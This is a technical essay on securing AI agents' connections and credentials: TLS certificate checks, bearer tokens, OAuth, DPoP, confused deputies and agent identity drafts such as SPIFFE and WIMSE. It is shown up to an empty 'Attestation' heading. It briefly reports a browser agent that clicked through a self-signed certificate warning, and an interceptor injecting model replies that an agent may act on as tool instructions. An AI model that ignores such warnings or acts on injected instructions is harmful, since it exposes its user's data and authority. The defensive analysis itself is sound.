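Rescorla leaves the detailed rules for validating certificates outside the TLS standard. A client that does not apply them can complete a handshake with an impostor without error. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) describes the two checks that matter most against a network attacker.

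The client first follows the chain of signatures from the server's certificate up to an authority on its list of trusted authorities. Each intermediate certificate must be marked as allowed to sign other certificates. If the client didn't check for this mark, the owner of any domain could use an ordinary certificate to sign a false one for airline.com. The client also checks that no certificate in the chain has expired.

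The client then compares the names in the server's certificate with the name it meant to reach. Of the client's checks, this one is the easiest to exploit if omitted, because the attacker doesn't need to forge a certificate or steal a key. The attacker registers a domain, gets a genuine certificate for it and presents that to a client that asked for airline.com. The chain and the dates are valid, and the attacker can sign the handshake because they hold the certificate's private key.

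Browsers also look for proof that the certificate is in the public logs, and some check whether it has been revoked. Many programming libraries do neither by default, and Georgiev and colleagues found that non-browser software handled revocation poorly or not at all.

### What the assistant now knows

These checks show that the other end of the connection controls a private key, and that an authority on the assistant's list certified the matching public key for airline.com. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the connection "speaks for" the key, and the key "speaks for" the domain name. Nobody on the network between the two ends can read the messages, or change or reorder them without detection.

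The airline may have last shown control of its domain name about 400 days ago, because a certificate authority can currently rely on a domain test for 200 days and then issue a certificate that lasts another 200. From March 2029 the maximum age of this evidence will be 57 days. A client can also resume an earlier session with a stored secret, and the server then sends no certificate. Rescorla limits each secret to seven days but notes that a server could keep extending the session by issuing new ones.

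Proof that someone controls a domain is not evidence that they are honest. A site that takes payment for flights and never issues tickets can get a certificate as easily as a real airline can, and so can the owner of a lookalike domain.

The airline learns even less about its caller, because in an ordinary TLS connection only the server authenticates. The airline can tell that all the messages on the connection come from one party. It needs a password or token, sent inside the connection, to determine who that party is and whether Ana authorized the request.

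TLS 1.3 optionally lets a returning client save time by sending data with its opening message, but this weakens the protection against repeated messages. An attacker can record this early data and send it again, and the server cannot always recognise the copy. Rescorla gives a duplicated purchase as an example of the harm, so an assistant should never place an order in early data.

TLS also doesn't give Ana proof of what the airline sent that she could show a third party. Both ends of the connection hold the same encryption keys, so either could have fabricated any message in a recording of the session. If the airline later denies having offered the $385 fare, Ana can't use the recording to prove to her bank that it did. She would need an offer that the airline had signed.

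### Mutual TLS and proxies

In mutual TLS, the server also requests a certificate from the client. The client signs a digest of the exchange so far, including the server's certificate, and the server checks the client's certificate chain and name. Kasselman and colleagues describe this as the most common way for agents to authenticate at the connection level. Mutual TLS identifies the calling program, but the airline still needs a token to know that the program acts for Ana. If the client sends no acceptable certificate, the server may refuse the connection or continue without authenticating the client, depending on its settings. TLS does not indicate to the client whether the server accepted its identity.

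These proofs cover only a single connection, and large sites rarely let customers connect directly to the program that sells the tickets. Instead, the TLS session ends at a proxy or load balancer, often run by another company such as Cloudflare, which reads the request and forwards it over a second connection. The proxy legitimately holds a key certified for airline.com, so the assistant's checks succeed. The assistant cannot see where the second connection leads or whether it is encrypted.

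With mutual TLS, the proxy can check the assistant's certificate but cannot pass the proof on to the ticketing program. The assistant's signature covers its handshake with the proxy, including that connection's key shares, so it is not valid for any other connection. This stops interceptors from reusing the signature, but it also stops the airline's own load balancer from forwarding it as proof. Instead, the proxy usually writes the client's name into a header of the forwarded request. This is safe only if the ticketing program accepts requests from no other source and the proxy deletes any such header that a client wrote. Otherwise, anyone could pose as Ana's assistant by putting its name in that header.

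For such cases, Kasselman and colleagues use signatures on the requests themselves, which remain valid through any number of proxies. Because these signatures aren't tied to a particular connection, the receiver has to rely on short lifetimes and single-use identifiers to guard against copied requests.

Many companies also run proxies on the client's side. To inspect their staff's traffic, they end TLS at the proxy, which issues a substitute certificate for each site under a root certificate installed on the company's computers. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) warns that a site with an expired certificate can then appear valid, because the browser receives only the substitute. If Ana's assistant runs on a work laptop and trusts that root, all its checks may pass even though it has connected to her employer's proxy instead of the site.

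### Software that skips the checks

In 2012, Georgiev and colleagues examined software other than browsers and found certificate checking broken in much of it, including payment libraries from Amazon and PayPal, several online shopping carts and Chase's Android banking app. They posed as the real servers, using self-signed certificates and a genuine certificate for an unrelated domain, and the vulnerable programs connected and sent them secrets.

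Programmers had misread the options of TLS libraries that were themselves mostly correct, so the researchers didn't need to break any cryptography. In the data-transfer library curl, the setting for the name check took three values, and only the value 2 turned on the full check. Amazon's PHP payments library set it to "true", which became 1 and disabled the check its programmers were trying to enable. Java's low-level TLS interface silently skipped the name check unless the program had set a particular field to "HTTPS".

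*The Most Dangerous Code in the World* called curl's interface "almost perversely bad". In a mailing-list post with the same title, Stenberg (2012), curl's lead developer, attributed this criticism to the three-valued setting. Curl later rejected the value 1, and now treats it as 2. Python's standard web client has checked certificates and names by default since the end of 2014. An agent built on current libraries will therefore usually make these checks unless somebody turns them off, which often requires changing only one setting.

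Nobody has published a survey of how often agents that call services through such libraries skip the checks, but *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents that operate a browser. According to Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices*, two gave no warning about revoked certificates, and one gave none about expired or self-signed certificates. In another case, the browser displayed a warning about a self-signed certificate and the model clicked through it. The programs of 2012 had no equivalent of this failure. HSTS would have prevented the click, but only on sites that use it.

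In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers write a TLS client in Java, half of them with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4o. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security. None of the 44 programs checked the server's name, and three accepted any certificate, including one written with Copilot. The task used the Java toolkit that Georgiev and colleagues had described 14 years earlier as silently omitting the name check. When the researchers later asked Copilot to improve the code's security, it added the check in 42% of cases. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and there are no comparable results for current coding agents.

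Two studies of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, give only weak evidence that certificate checks work. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, sorted 24 published flaws by type, and none of the types was certificate checking. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, scanned the code of 222 MCP servers, and certificate checking was not among the five most common weaknesses. However, the first sample is small, and the second covers servers, whereas the client is responsible for checking a server's certificate. *MCP-38* (2026) lists clients that accept any certificate as a threat but does not estimate how many there are.

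Old mistakes in certificate checking persist. go-micro, a framework for connecting services, skipped certificate verification by default until version 6.0.0, according to an October 2026 entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. Browserbase's *Certificate validation* describes a setting that makes its hosted browsers accept any certificate for a whole session, and warns that an attacker could then alter traffic undetected.

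Emlog Pro, a publishing system with AI features, turned off TLS certificate verification on its connections to its language model providers. CodeAnt AI's *Disabled TLS Cert Validation (CWE-295) in Emlog Pro AI* reports that an interceptor could steal the keys to its provider accounts and inject replies that the application might treat as instructions to call tools. Because an agent acts on the model's replies, an interceptor could choose what the agent does with the access its user has given it.

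## Why do permissions depend on an authenticated channel?

Ana has let her assistant read her calendar but not change it. The calendar service can apply that limit only if it can tell which requests come from the assistant. The dependence has four steps:

1. A permission is a rule about a principal, such as "Ana's assistant may read Ana's calendar".
2. To apply the rule, the service must attribute each request to a principal.
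3. The service receives only what arrives on a channel, so it has to attribute the request from evidence there, such as a client certificate, a signature or a token.
4. If someone else can supply the same evidence, the service applies the assistant's rule to them.

So a rule checked over an unverified channel can't keep out anyone who gets onto that channel. It may still limit what they do. A thief with a read-only credential can't delete Ana's appointments, but the rule no longer controls who reads them.

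Kasselman and colleagues present a stack in which authorization depends on authentication, and authentication depends on credentials and identifiers. The permission check cannot detect a failure in a lower layer.

### Three ways to lose a read-only token

Suppose the assistant holds an access token that lasts an hour and has the scope "read". It is a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same way as anyone else who has it. The assistant sends it in a header of each request:

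`Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM`

The calendar service checks that the authorization server issued the token and that the token has not expired and covers reading. Nothing in the request shows whether the sender is the program that originally received the token.

If an attacker has tampered with the calendar's DNS records and the assistant's software skips the certificate checks, the assistant will send its token to the attacker's server. The attacker can then open a valid TLS connection to the real calendar and read Ana's appointments for the rest of the hour. The attacker can also return a fake calendar, so that the assistant books a flight for a week when Ana is busy. A read-only permission doesn't prevent this, because it limits the requests the assistant can make, not the replies it receives. Jones and Hardt therefore require the client to verify the server's identity and certificate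 chain before it presents a token.

Tokens also leak without any attack on the network. Jones and Hardt let clients put a token in a web address but advised against it, because browser histories and server logs record addresses. Developers often keep traces of an agent's tool calls to find out why it did something, and if a trace contains complete requests, it also contains their tokens. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, says that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs.

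Even a service that receives a token legitimately can misuse it. Suppose Ana has let the assistant read only her calendar, and her calendar and mail services accept tokens from the same authorization server. If the mail service checks the signature and the word "read" but not which service the token is for, whoever runs the calendar service could present the assistant's token to the mail service and read Ana's mail. Jones and Hardt call this token redirect.

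### From signed requests to bearer tokens

OAuth 1.0 was harder to abuse in these ways. Web developers drew it up in 2007, before they could rely on every site to use TLS. In its usual form, the client held two secrets, one for itself and one for the token. For each request, the client combined the method, the address, the parameters, a timestamp and a one-time random number into a string, and computed an HMAC of it with both secrets. The service repeated the calculation and compared the results. The client never sent the secrets with the request, so someone who copied a request could not use it to make a different one.

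Many developers struggled with OAuth signatures, because the check failed if the two sides encoded even one character differently. In October 2010, David Recordon of Facebook wrote that generating signatures had been too difficult. Laurie (2010) disagreed and blamed the people promoting OAuth, who had not provided libraries for the tricky parts and were "expecting everyone to bake it themselves".

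OAuth 2.0, published in 2012, made bearer tokens over TLS the normal case. Its lead author, Eran Hammer, had resigned that summer and withdrawn his name from the specification. Hammer (2012), in *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell*, objected that tokens were no longer tied to a particular client and that the protocol relied on TLS alone. He accepted that a developer with a deep understanding of web security could build something secure with it, but expected most developers not to. Two years earlier, writing as Hammer-Lahav (2010) in *shared symmetric secret*, he had proposed adding a warning to the draft, telling developers that the token string "acts as a password" and needed the same care.

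Yaron Goland had answered an earlier version of this objection in *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*. Goland asked what OAuth 1.0's signatures would achieve if a developer had turned off certificate checks and an attacker intercepted the connection. The attacker could still read everything, and could alter responses because the service did not sign them. The attacker could also alter the body of any request unless it was an HTML form, and could repeat requests, since large systems rarely kept the database of one-time numbers needed to detect copies. Goland argued that short lifetimes and restricted audiences already limited the damage from a stolen bearer token.

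Goland was right that signatures do not make up for a broken channel, but an interceptor can do more damage with a bearer token than with OAuth 1.0. It can compose its own requests until the token expires, while under OAuth 1.0 it is limited to requests that the client actually makes. Limiting the token's audience does not prevent this when the false server is posing as the calendar, because the stolen token is valid at the real calendar.

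The adoption of OAuth 2.0 is weaker evidence of its simplicity than it seems. Developers could use it with a few lines of code and no cryptography, but by 2012 it was also the only way into a growing share of Google's services, so developers who wanted those services had no choice. Hammer had predicted wide adoption "given the lack of alternatives".

### Restricting where a token works

The repair for token redirect is the token's audience field, as long as every service rejects tokens meant for another. The authorization server can fill in that field only if it knows where the client will use the token. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, an internet standard from 2020, added a parameter for this purpose. When the assistant asks for a token, it includes

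`resource=https://cal.example.com/`

and the authorization server copies that address, or an identifier that stands for it, into the field. If Ana has approved access to both her calendar and her contacts, the assistant makes two requests and gets two tokens. Neither service can use the token it receives to get into the other.

A client may also ask for one token that covers several services, but Campbell and colleagues discourage this because any of those services could then use the token at all the others. A token with the scopes "read" and "write" for two services also grants both scopes at both services, unless the authorization server restricts them. When many customers share a host, the address must also identify the customer, or one customer could use a token to access another's data.

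Audience restriction has proved too cumbersome for many deployments, according to the 2023 DPoP standard described below. It also depends on the authorization server honouring the resource parameter, which the client cannot always verify. McGuinness and Hanson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, propose that the server state in its reply which resource the token is for, so that the client can catch a mix-up before sending the token.

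### Tying a token to a key

Restricting a token to one audience doesn't stop a thief who copies it from a log, since the thief can send it to the intended service. To prevent this, the service must require proof that the sender holds a particular private key. Tokens that work only with such proof are called sender-constrained.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues and also from 2020, describes a method that uses the client certificate from mutual TLS. The assistant connects to the authorization server with its certificate, and the server writes a SHA-256 digest of that certificate into the token. When the assistant later connects to the calendar with the same certificate, the calendar computes the digest and compares it with the one in the token. If they differ, the calendar must refuse the request. A thief who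 has copied both the token and the certificate still can't use the token without the private key.

The calendar checks only that the same key is present at both steps. The certificate's issuer and the name on it don't matter, so a certificate that the assistant signed itself works just as well.

This method is awkward to deploy. The calendar must request a certificate during the handshake, before it has received the token that would show whether one is needed. Web browsers respond by asking the user to choose a certificate, which confuses people. Load balancers also complicate this method, as they do any use of mutual TLS. Tokens stop working when the client replaces its certificate, so an agent that renews its certificate every hour needs new tokens every hour.

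Token Binding, a standard finished in 2018, was an attempt to avoid client certificates. The browser generated a key pair for each site and signed a value derived from the current TLS connection, so a copied signature was useless on any other connection. It could protect login cookies as well as tokens. But browsers, TLS libraries, web servers and any proxies that ended TLS all had to support it, and nobody gained much by adding support first. Google removed its experimental support from Chrome the same year, which left site owners with little reason to continue.

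Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, cite the lack of support for Token Binding as one reason for a method that works above TLS. With DPoP the client generates a key pair and proves that it holds the private key when it asks for a token. The authorization server puts a digest of the public key into the token. The client then attaches a new signed proof to every request. For a request to read Ana's calendar, the proof contains:

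| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| typ | "dpop+jwt" | Stops anyone from passing off a signature made for another purpose |
| alg | The signature method | Tells the service how to check the signature |
| jwk | The assistant's public key | Lets the service compare it with the digest in the token |
| jti | A random identifier | Lets the service reject a second use |
| htm | GET | Ties the proof to one kind of request |
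| htu | https://cal.example.com/events | Ties the proof to one address |
| iat | The time of creation | Lets the service reject old proofs |
| ath | A SHA-256 digest of the token | Ties the proof to one token |
| nonce | A recent value from the service, if it supplies one | Shows that the client made the proof recently |

The service checks the signature against the public key in the proof, then checks that this key matches the token and that the proof's other fields match the request. The standard's examples use the P-256 elliptic curve, which Chrome will soon refuse in certificate authorities' keys, but the client and the service can agree on another signing method.

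DPoP brings back the signatures that OAuth 2.0 dropped, but avoids most of the work that made them unpopular. The client signs only the request's method and its address up to any question mark, so the two sides rarely disagree about what to sign. However, the proof does not cover the body of the request. If the assistant buys Ana's ticket with a DPoP token and someone inside the airline's network changes $385 to $585 in the body, the proof still passes.

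Copied proofs are also a problem. A service can reject a proof whose identifier it has already seen, but Fett and colleagues concede that this may not be feasible when several servers share one address and keep no common record. Goland described much the same difficulty in OAuth 1.0. Somebody who controls the client can also prepare proofs with future dates and use them elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this to get around the bank's audit controls. Nonces prevent this, because nobody can sign a value that the service has not yet issued.

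The repairs cover different failures:

| Failure | Audience restriction | Certificate-bound token | DPoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false server posing as the calendar receives the token | No help, as the token is valid at the real calendar | The attacker lacks the key | The attacker lacks the key but can forward a fresh proof |
| A thief copies the token from a log | No help | The thief lacks the key | The thief lacks the key, and a copied proof soon expires |
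| The calendar's operator presents the token to the mail service | The mail service rejects it | The operator lacks the key | The operator lacks the key |
| The assistant itself sends the calendar token to the mail service | The mail service rejects it | No help | No help |

DPoP is weakest against a server that impersonates the real one. If the assistant mistakes an attacker's server for the real calendar, it writes the real calendar's address into the proof. The attacker can then forward the token and proof together, and the real calendar will accept them. Certificate-bound tokens resist this attack because the client's signature in mutual TLS is not valid on any other connection. Fett and colleagues therefore require HTTPS and server authentication. A DPoP token still depends on a verified channel, though a mistake lets the attacker forward a single request rather than use the token freely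 for an hour.

All these repairs work only if the service does the checking. A calendar service that doesn't support DPoP will probably ignore the extra field and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Fett and colleagues note that this makes gradual upgrades easier, but it also means that Ana's token is only as safe as the weakest checks among the services that accept it.

### The theft from Salesloft Drift

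In August 2025 attackers needed only stolen bearer tokens to take data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, used these OAuth tokens to reach its customers' accounts at other companies, chiefly Salesforce. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that the attackers had been in its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers exported large volumes of Salesforce data from August 8 to at least August 18. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the group as knowing of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. On August 9 the attackers also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift, according to Wiz, a cloud security company. Google, Salesforce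 and Salesloft then revoked the tokens.

The attackers connected to the real Salesforce and presented real tokens, and Salesforce attributed their requests to Drift. They did not have to break TLS or trick Drift into calling a false server. Audience restriction would have made little difference, because they used the Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. Short access token lifetimes would not have been enough either, because the attackers also took refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

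Binding the tokens to a key is the fix most likely to have helped, but only if Drift had stored the key separately, because intruders who find tokens and private keys in the same place will copy both. An existing OAuth safeguard has the same weakness. A client with its own credentials must present them whenever it uses a refresh token, which doesn't help if the thief has stolen the credentials too. If Drift had kept its keys in hardware that does not release them, the attackers could have made valid requests only while they could run code on Drift's systems. Narrower permissions would have reduced the amount that anyone holding the tokens could export.

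### The confused deputy

A system that authenticates every request can still carry one out using the wrong party's authority. Norm Hardy (1988) gave the classic example in *The Confused Deputy*. A company ran a compiler on a shared computer, and the compiler had permission to write in a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data.

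The operating system had identified the compiler correctly and applied the right rule to it. But the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and its request to open a file did not specify which authority it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

Agents and their tools can easily become confused deputies. Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant runs one export tool for all its customers and gives it a token that opens every customer's calendar. Another customer, Ben, asks the tool to copy a calendar and gives it the identifier of Ana's calendar. The calendar service authenticates the tool, finds that the tool may read Ana's calendar, and sends the entries, which the tool passes on to Ben. Mutual TLS, an audience restriction and DPoP would all have worked as designed without preventing this. The tool should have used a token limited to Ben's authority,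 or checked whether Ben was allowed to see that calendar. A model that follows instructions hidden in a web page can also become a confused deputy.

### Authority without identity

Hardy offered the story as a reason to use capabilities, but it also raises an objection to the first step of the argument. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term in 1966. With capabilities, the compiler's user would pass a reference to a file they could already write to, instead of typing a file name. The user would have no reference to the billing file and so couldn't pass one, and the compiler would never have to check the user's identity.

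On this view, a permission need not be a rule about a principal, because the service only has to check that the request includes a valid reference. The view also holds that designs that start by identifying the caller create the conditions for confused deputies. The objection is right about the caller, since a service can grant access without knowing who is making the request. For example, a calendar link containing a long random string works without anyone logging in, which is enough for sharing a list of public holidays.

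Capabilities still require a verified channel. Inside a single computer, the operating system can prevent programs from accessing references they have not received. Across a network, a reference is usually a string of characters, and anybody who copies the string has the capability. Ana's assistant must therefore verify that it is connected to the real calendar before sending a reference, as it would with a bearer token. Some capability systems, including the programming language E, put a digest of the host's public key in the reference, which lets a program verify the host without certificate authorities or domain names. This still authenticates a channel, but the principal is a key instead of a name.

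Bearer tokens share this weakness of capabilities but not their main advantage. A token carries authority, but the object is usually identified separately, in the address or body of the request. The export tool could therefore combine its own powerful token with an identifier from Ben. Requiring Ben to supply a separate token for each calendar would have prevented the leak.

Capabilities also make Ana's dispute with the airline harder to settle. If the airline gives each customer's agent a different reference, its log can show which reference was used to pay for the ticket, but not whether the assistant or a thief presented it. Binding the reference to a key would provide better evidence, but the assistant could then no longer simply hand the reference to another agent. Being able to do so is one of the main conveniences of capabilities and the reason for designs such as macaroons, tokens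 whose permissions a holder can narrow before passing them on.

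## How does a running agent get an identity of its own?

Certificate-bound tokens and DPoP work only if the agent holds a private key, and many agents don't have one. They send an API key that somebody pasted into a configuration file, or they work inside a browser where the user has already logged in. In both cases, the service can't tell the agent from anyone else who has the same API key or cookie.

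### API keys in practice

For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) collected 5,205 public code repositories for MCP servers and had a language model read their README files. About 53% of the servers relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which rarely expire, and 8.5% used OAuth. Another 26.4% mentioned credentials, but the model couldn't determine which kind, so the true shares of both could be higher. The survey dates from October 2025 and covers what developers documented, not what users configured. Its publisher, Astrix, sells a product that replaces static keys.

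Part of the cause is that developers copied early examples. Skverer notes that almost all the sample servers released with MCP in November 2024 used long-lived tokens or plain passwords, and that thousands of developers followed them. MCP added OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many of the services behind these servers don't support OAuth, so the tools have to ask users for API keys.

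At a company, an employee who creates an agent usually has no right to issue credentials at the services the agent will use, according to *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026). As a result, all the agents in an installation share one credential, and if one of them deletes a customer's record, the service's log can't show which agent did it.

Of the servers that take API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. An agent that can run commands on the same machine can often read those settings too, which gives the language model access to the key.

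### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened at the end of January 2026. Each agent received an API key when it registered and used it to post. Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. Moltbook sent a database key to every visitor's browser, which is normal for that kind of database, but the site's owner had not turned on the rules that limit what the key can do.

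The database contained the API keys of about 1.5 million agents. Anyone who copied a key could post and send messages as that agent, and Moltbook could not detect it. Wiz counted only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents and found that the site did not check whether an "agent" was a program at all. Moltbook fixed the vulnerability within hours of the report.

If the agents had held private keys and the database had stored only the matching public keys, reading the database would not have let an attacker pose as an agent. An attacker with write access could still have done so by replacing an agent's public key with their own.

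### SPIFFE

An operator could keep the API key in an encrypted vault, but the agent would then need a credential to open the vault. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming programs in data centres, avoids this by having the surrounding system recognise the program. In SPIRE, its reference implementation, the process works like this:

1. The company behind Ana's assistant sets up a signing service for its trust domain, the group of machines and programs whose names that service controls. It gives the assistant a name in that domain, `spiffe://assistant.example/booking`.
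2. The company registers which program may use the name, for example one that runs from a software image with a certain digest under the account "booking".
3. When a machine starts, a helper program on it proves to the signing service which machine it is, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
4. The assistant starts and asks the helper for a credential over a connection that never leaves the machine. It presents no password.
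5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and compares that process's account and software image with the registration.
6. If they match, the helper generates a key pair, and the signing service issues a certificate for the name, by default for one hour.
7. About halfway through the hour, the helper obtains a new certificate with a new key and passes it to the assistant.

Nobody has to copy a secret into a file, and a stolen key is useful for an hour at most. The company can end the assistant's access by deleting the registration and waiting for the last certificate to expire.

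The scheme relies on the operating system and the cloud provider, so an intruder with full control of a machine can obtain the credentials of any program registered to run there. For services that can't handle certificates, SPIFFE offers a bearer token, which anyone who steals it can use.

### The Agent Identity Management System

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues applies this machinery to agents. Its authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. One of them, Jeff Lombardo, explains in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that new proposals for agent identity kept reinventing existing parts: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." The draft therefore defines no new protocol. It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a set of functions that one product or several can provide:

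| Component | What the draft recommends |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Exactly one stable name per agent, which may be a SPIFFE name |
| Credentials | A certificate or token that ties the name to a key and soon expires |
| Provisioning | Automatic issue and renewal, after a check of the agent and its surroundings |
| Authentication | Mutual TLS, signed proofs in the requests, or both |
| Authorization | OAuth access tokens |
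| Monitoring and remediation | Tamper-evident logs, and alerts that lead services to withdraw access |
| Policy and compliance | Left to each organisation |

Besides confirming a name, the check before each renewal can affect which name the agent gets and how long the credential lasts. An operator could, for example, refuse to renew the credential of an assistant that runs an outdated library.

WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has adopted the draft. The group's version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, has replaced Kasselman and colleagues' original, which was last updated in September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which may still change a good deal before it becomes a standard.

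Most speakers at the group's July meeting supported adopting the draft, according to the IETF minutes, but one opposed adoption because the draft conflated definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload, and asked whether a program with only a client identifier and a secret counts as one. This doubt matters for consumer agents because an assistant running on Ana's laptop has no signing service to recognise it, and Ana, as the laptop's administrator, can change the program or copy its key.

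### Proof in the connection or in the request

A proxy can't pass on the proof that an agent gives in mutual TLS, so WIMSE is also developing proofs that travel inside the request. They start from a Workload Identity Token, which contains the agent's name and public key and is signed by the trust domain's signing service. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) describes two credential formats, this token and a certificate.

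With each request, the agent sends this identity token and a Workload Proof Token that it has just signed with its private key. The proof token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a digest of the identity token. It can also include digests of other tokens, such as one that authorizes a particular transaction. The recipient checks the signing service's signature on the identity token, then uses the public key in that token to check the proof token.

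The key behind a DPoP proof can be anonymous, but the identity token adds a name that a signing service has confirmed. Like a DPoP proof, the proof token doesn't cover the request body. HTTP Message Signatures, the group's other method, can cover the body, but proof tokens also work outside the web, for example in message queues, where a request may wait for minutes after the sender has disconnected.

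Both methods are still drafts. Brian Campbell, who edits the proof-token draft, told the July meeting that he sees WIMSE's methods as meant for calls within a trust domain and OAuth for calls that leave it. On that view, the assistant would use a proof token with its company's fare database and an OAuth token with the airline.

### Client certificates between strangers

Mutual TLS works well inside a company, where every program trusts the same signing service. The assistant and the airline belong to different companies, so they share no such service. Until recently, they could have used the public certificate authorities instead. A certificate lists what its key may be used for, and public authorities routinely listed both "server" and "client", so the assistant's company could have used its website's certificate to identify its agents.

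Public certificate authorities are ceasing to issue certificates that clients can use to identify themselves, because of browser makers' rules. Google's 2025 rules required the authorities that Chrome trusts to issue certificates only for servers, with a deadline of June 15, 2026 for new certificates. Let's Encrypt removed client authentication from its standard certificates on February 11, 2026. Google wants these authorities to serve only websites because their other users, such as payment terminals that are hard to update, had slowed security changes for the web.

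A public client certificate proved only that the client's owner controlled a domain. But public certificate authorities were the only ones that two companies with no prior relationship both already trusted. Companies can instead exchange the keys of their private authorities in advance, which works for a bank and its long-term suppliers but not for connecting thousands of assistants to every airline.

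Another approach is to publish the keys on the web. At the July meeting, Arndt Schwenkschuster and Yaroslav Rosomakho proposed a standard document through which others could find a trust domain's keys. If the airline downloads that document over HTTPS, it can use assistant.example's ordinary server certificate to check that the keys are genuine. Public certificate authorities would then still help identify agents, without issuing client certificates.

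### The Workload Authorization Grant

Publishing keys on the web also lets a hosting platform vouch for its agents. Cloud providers already do this for ordinary programs. A program uses a credential from the platform it runs on to get access elsewhere, so it doesn't have to manage secrets (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026). Carleton, who works at Anthropic, adapts the idea for platforms that host many agents for each customer. He published the first version as an exploratory draft in August 2026, and authors from OpenAI and other companies have since joined him. Anthropic has enabled beta support, according to *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026).

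Suppose Ana's employer, Acme, has fifty agents on such a platform, and they all work with the same customer-support service. In the August version, the process is as follows:

1. An Acme administrator registers the platform's issuer address for Acme with the support service's authorization server, and specifies which properties of an agent give it which permissions. This happens once and involves no secrets.
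2. An employee creates an agent. The platform gives it a permanent identifier that it will never assign to another agent.
3. When the agent needs access, the platform signs a statement with the issuer, the agent's identifier, the intended recipient, an expiry time and properties such as `"groups": ["support-eng"]`. In the draft's example the statement is valid for five minutes.
4. The authorization server looks up the issuer's public keys over HTTPS, checks the signature and returns a short-lived access token. It must do so even if it has never seen this agent before.
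5. The support service applies Acme's rules to the properties and records the agent's identifier in its log.

Each of the fifty agents now appears separately in the log, and nobody had to set up fifty accounts. The server must not issue refresh tokens, so an intruder would not find a long-lived credential like those the attackers took from Drift.

In return, the support service has to trust the platform. The agent needs no key of its own, and the service can't independently check that the agent exists or belongs to the support group. Anyone who obtains the platform's signing key for Acme could invent an agent and give it the properties that grant the most power. The platform's role is like a certificate authority's, but less is at stake because the draft requires a separate issuer for each customer, and a service accepts only the issuers its customers have registered. But the draft has no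 equivalent of the public certificate logs that exposed Symantec's mistakes.

A signed statement is also a bearer credential, so anyone who steals it can use it. The August version leaves proof of a private key as an open problem. The platform retires an agent by no longer signing statements for it. If a statement lasts five minutes and an access token lasts one hour, the agent could keep its access for up to 65 minutes.

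The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf. It would let the support service recognise an Acme agent but wouldn't show that Ana had asked the agent to do anything. Vendors also implement similar arrangements differently. At the July meeting, a chair of the WIMSE group said that the three existing implementations were not alike and that the group should look into the differences.

### When the agent changes

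A name is useful only if people know what keeps it. In a typical SPIFFE deployment, the check covers the program and the machine, so much of what determines an agent's behavior can change without affecting the name:

| Change | Effect on the agent's identity |
|---|---|
| The operator rewrites its standing instructions | None, if they are stored outside the software image |
| The operator switches to another model over the network | None |
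| It stores something false in its memory | None |
| The operator starts a second copy | Both copies have the same name, with different keys |
| A thief copies the program to an outside machine | The copy gets no credential |

An operator could make the check stricter by registering a digest of the instructions and the model's version along with the program. But if each version had its own name, the agent would lose the permissions that Ana and her services had given it every time it was edited. Kasselman and colleagues want names to stay stable because permissions and audit records depend on them.

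Chan and colleagues use a narrower unit in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), where an instance can be a single chat session. They compare their scheme to aviation, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. An aircraft keeps its registration when the airline replaces an engine, and the maintenance record shows the new engine. An assistant could likewise keep its name while its log records the model and instructions used for each purchase. Carleton's draft would allow this because it separates the permanent identifier from changeable properties, but its example includes neither the model nor the instructions.

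US standards for agent identity are unsettled. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. In August, NIST argued that agents need a strong identity foundation.

### Attestation

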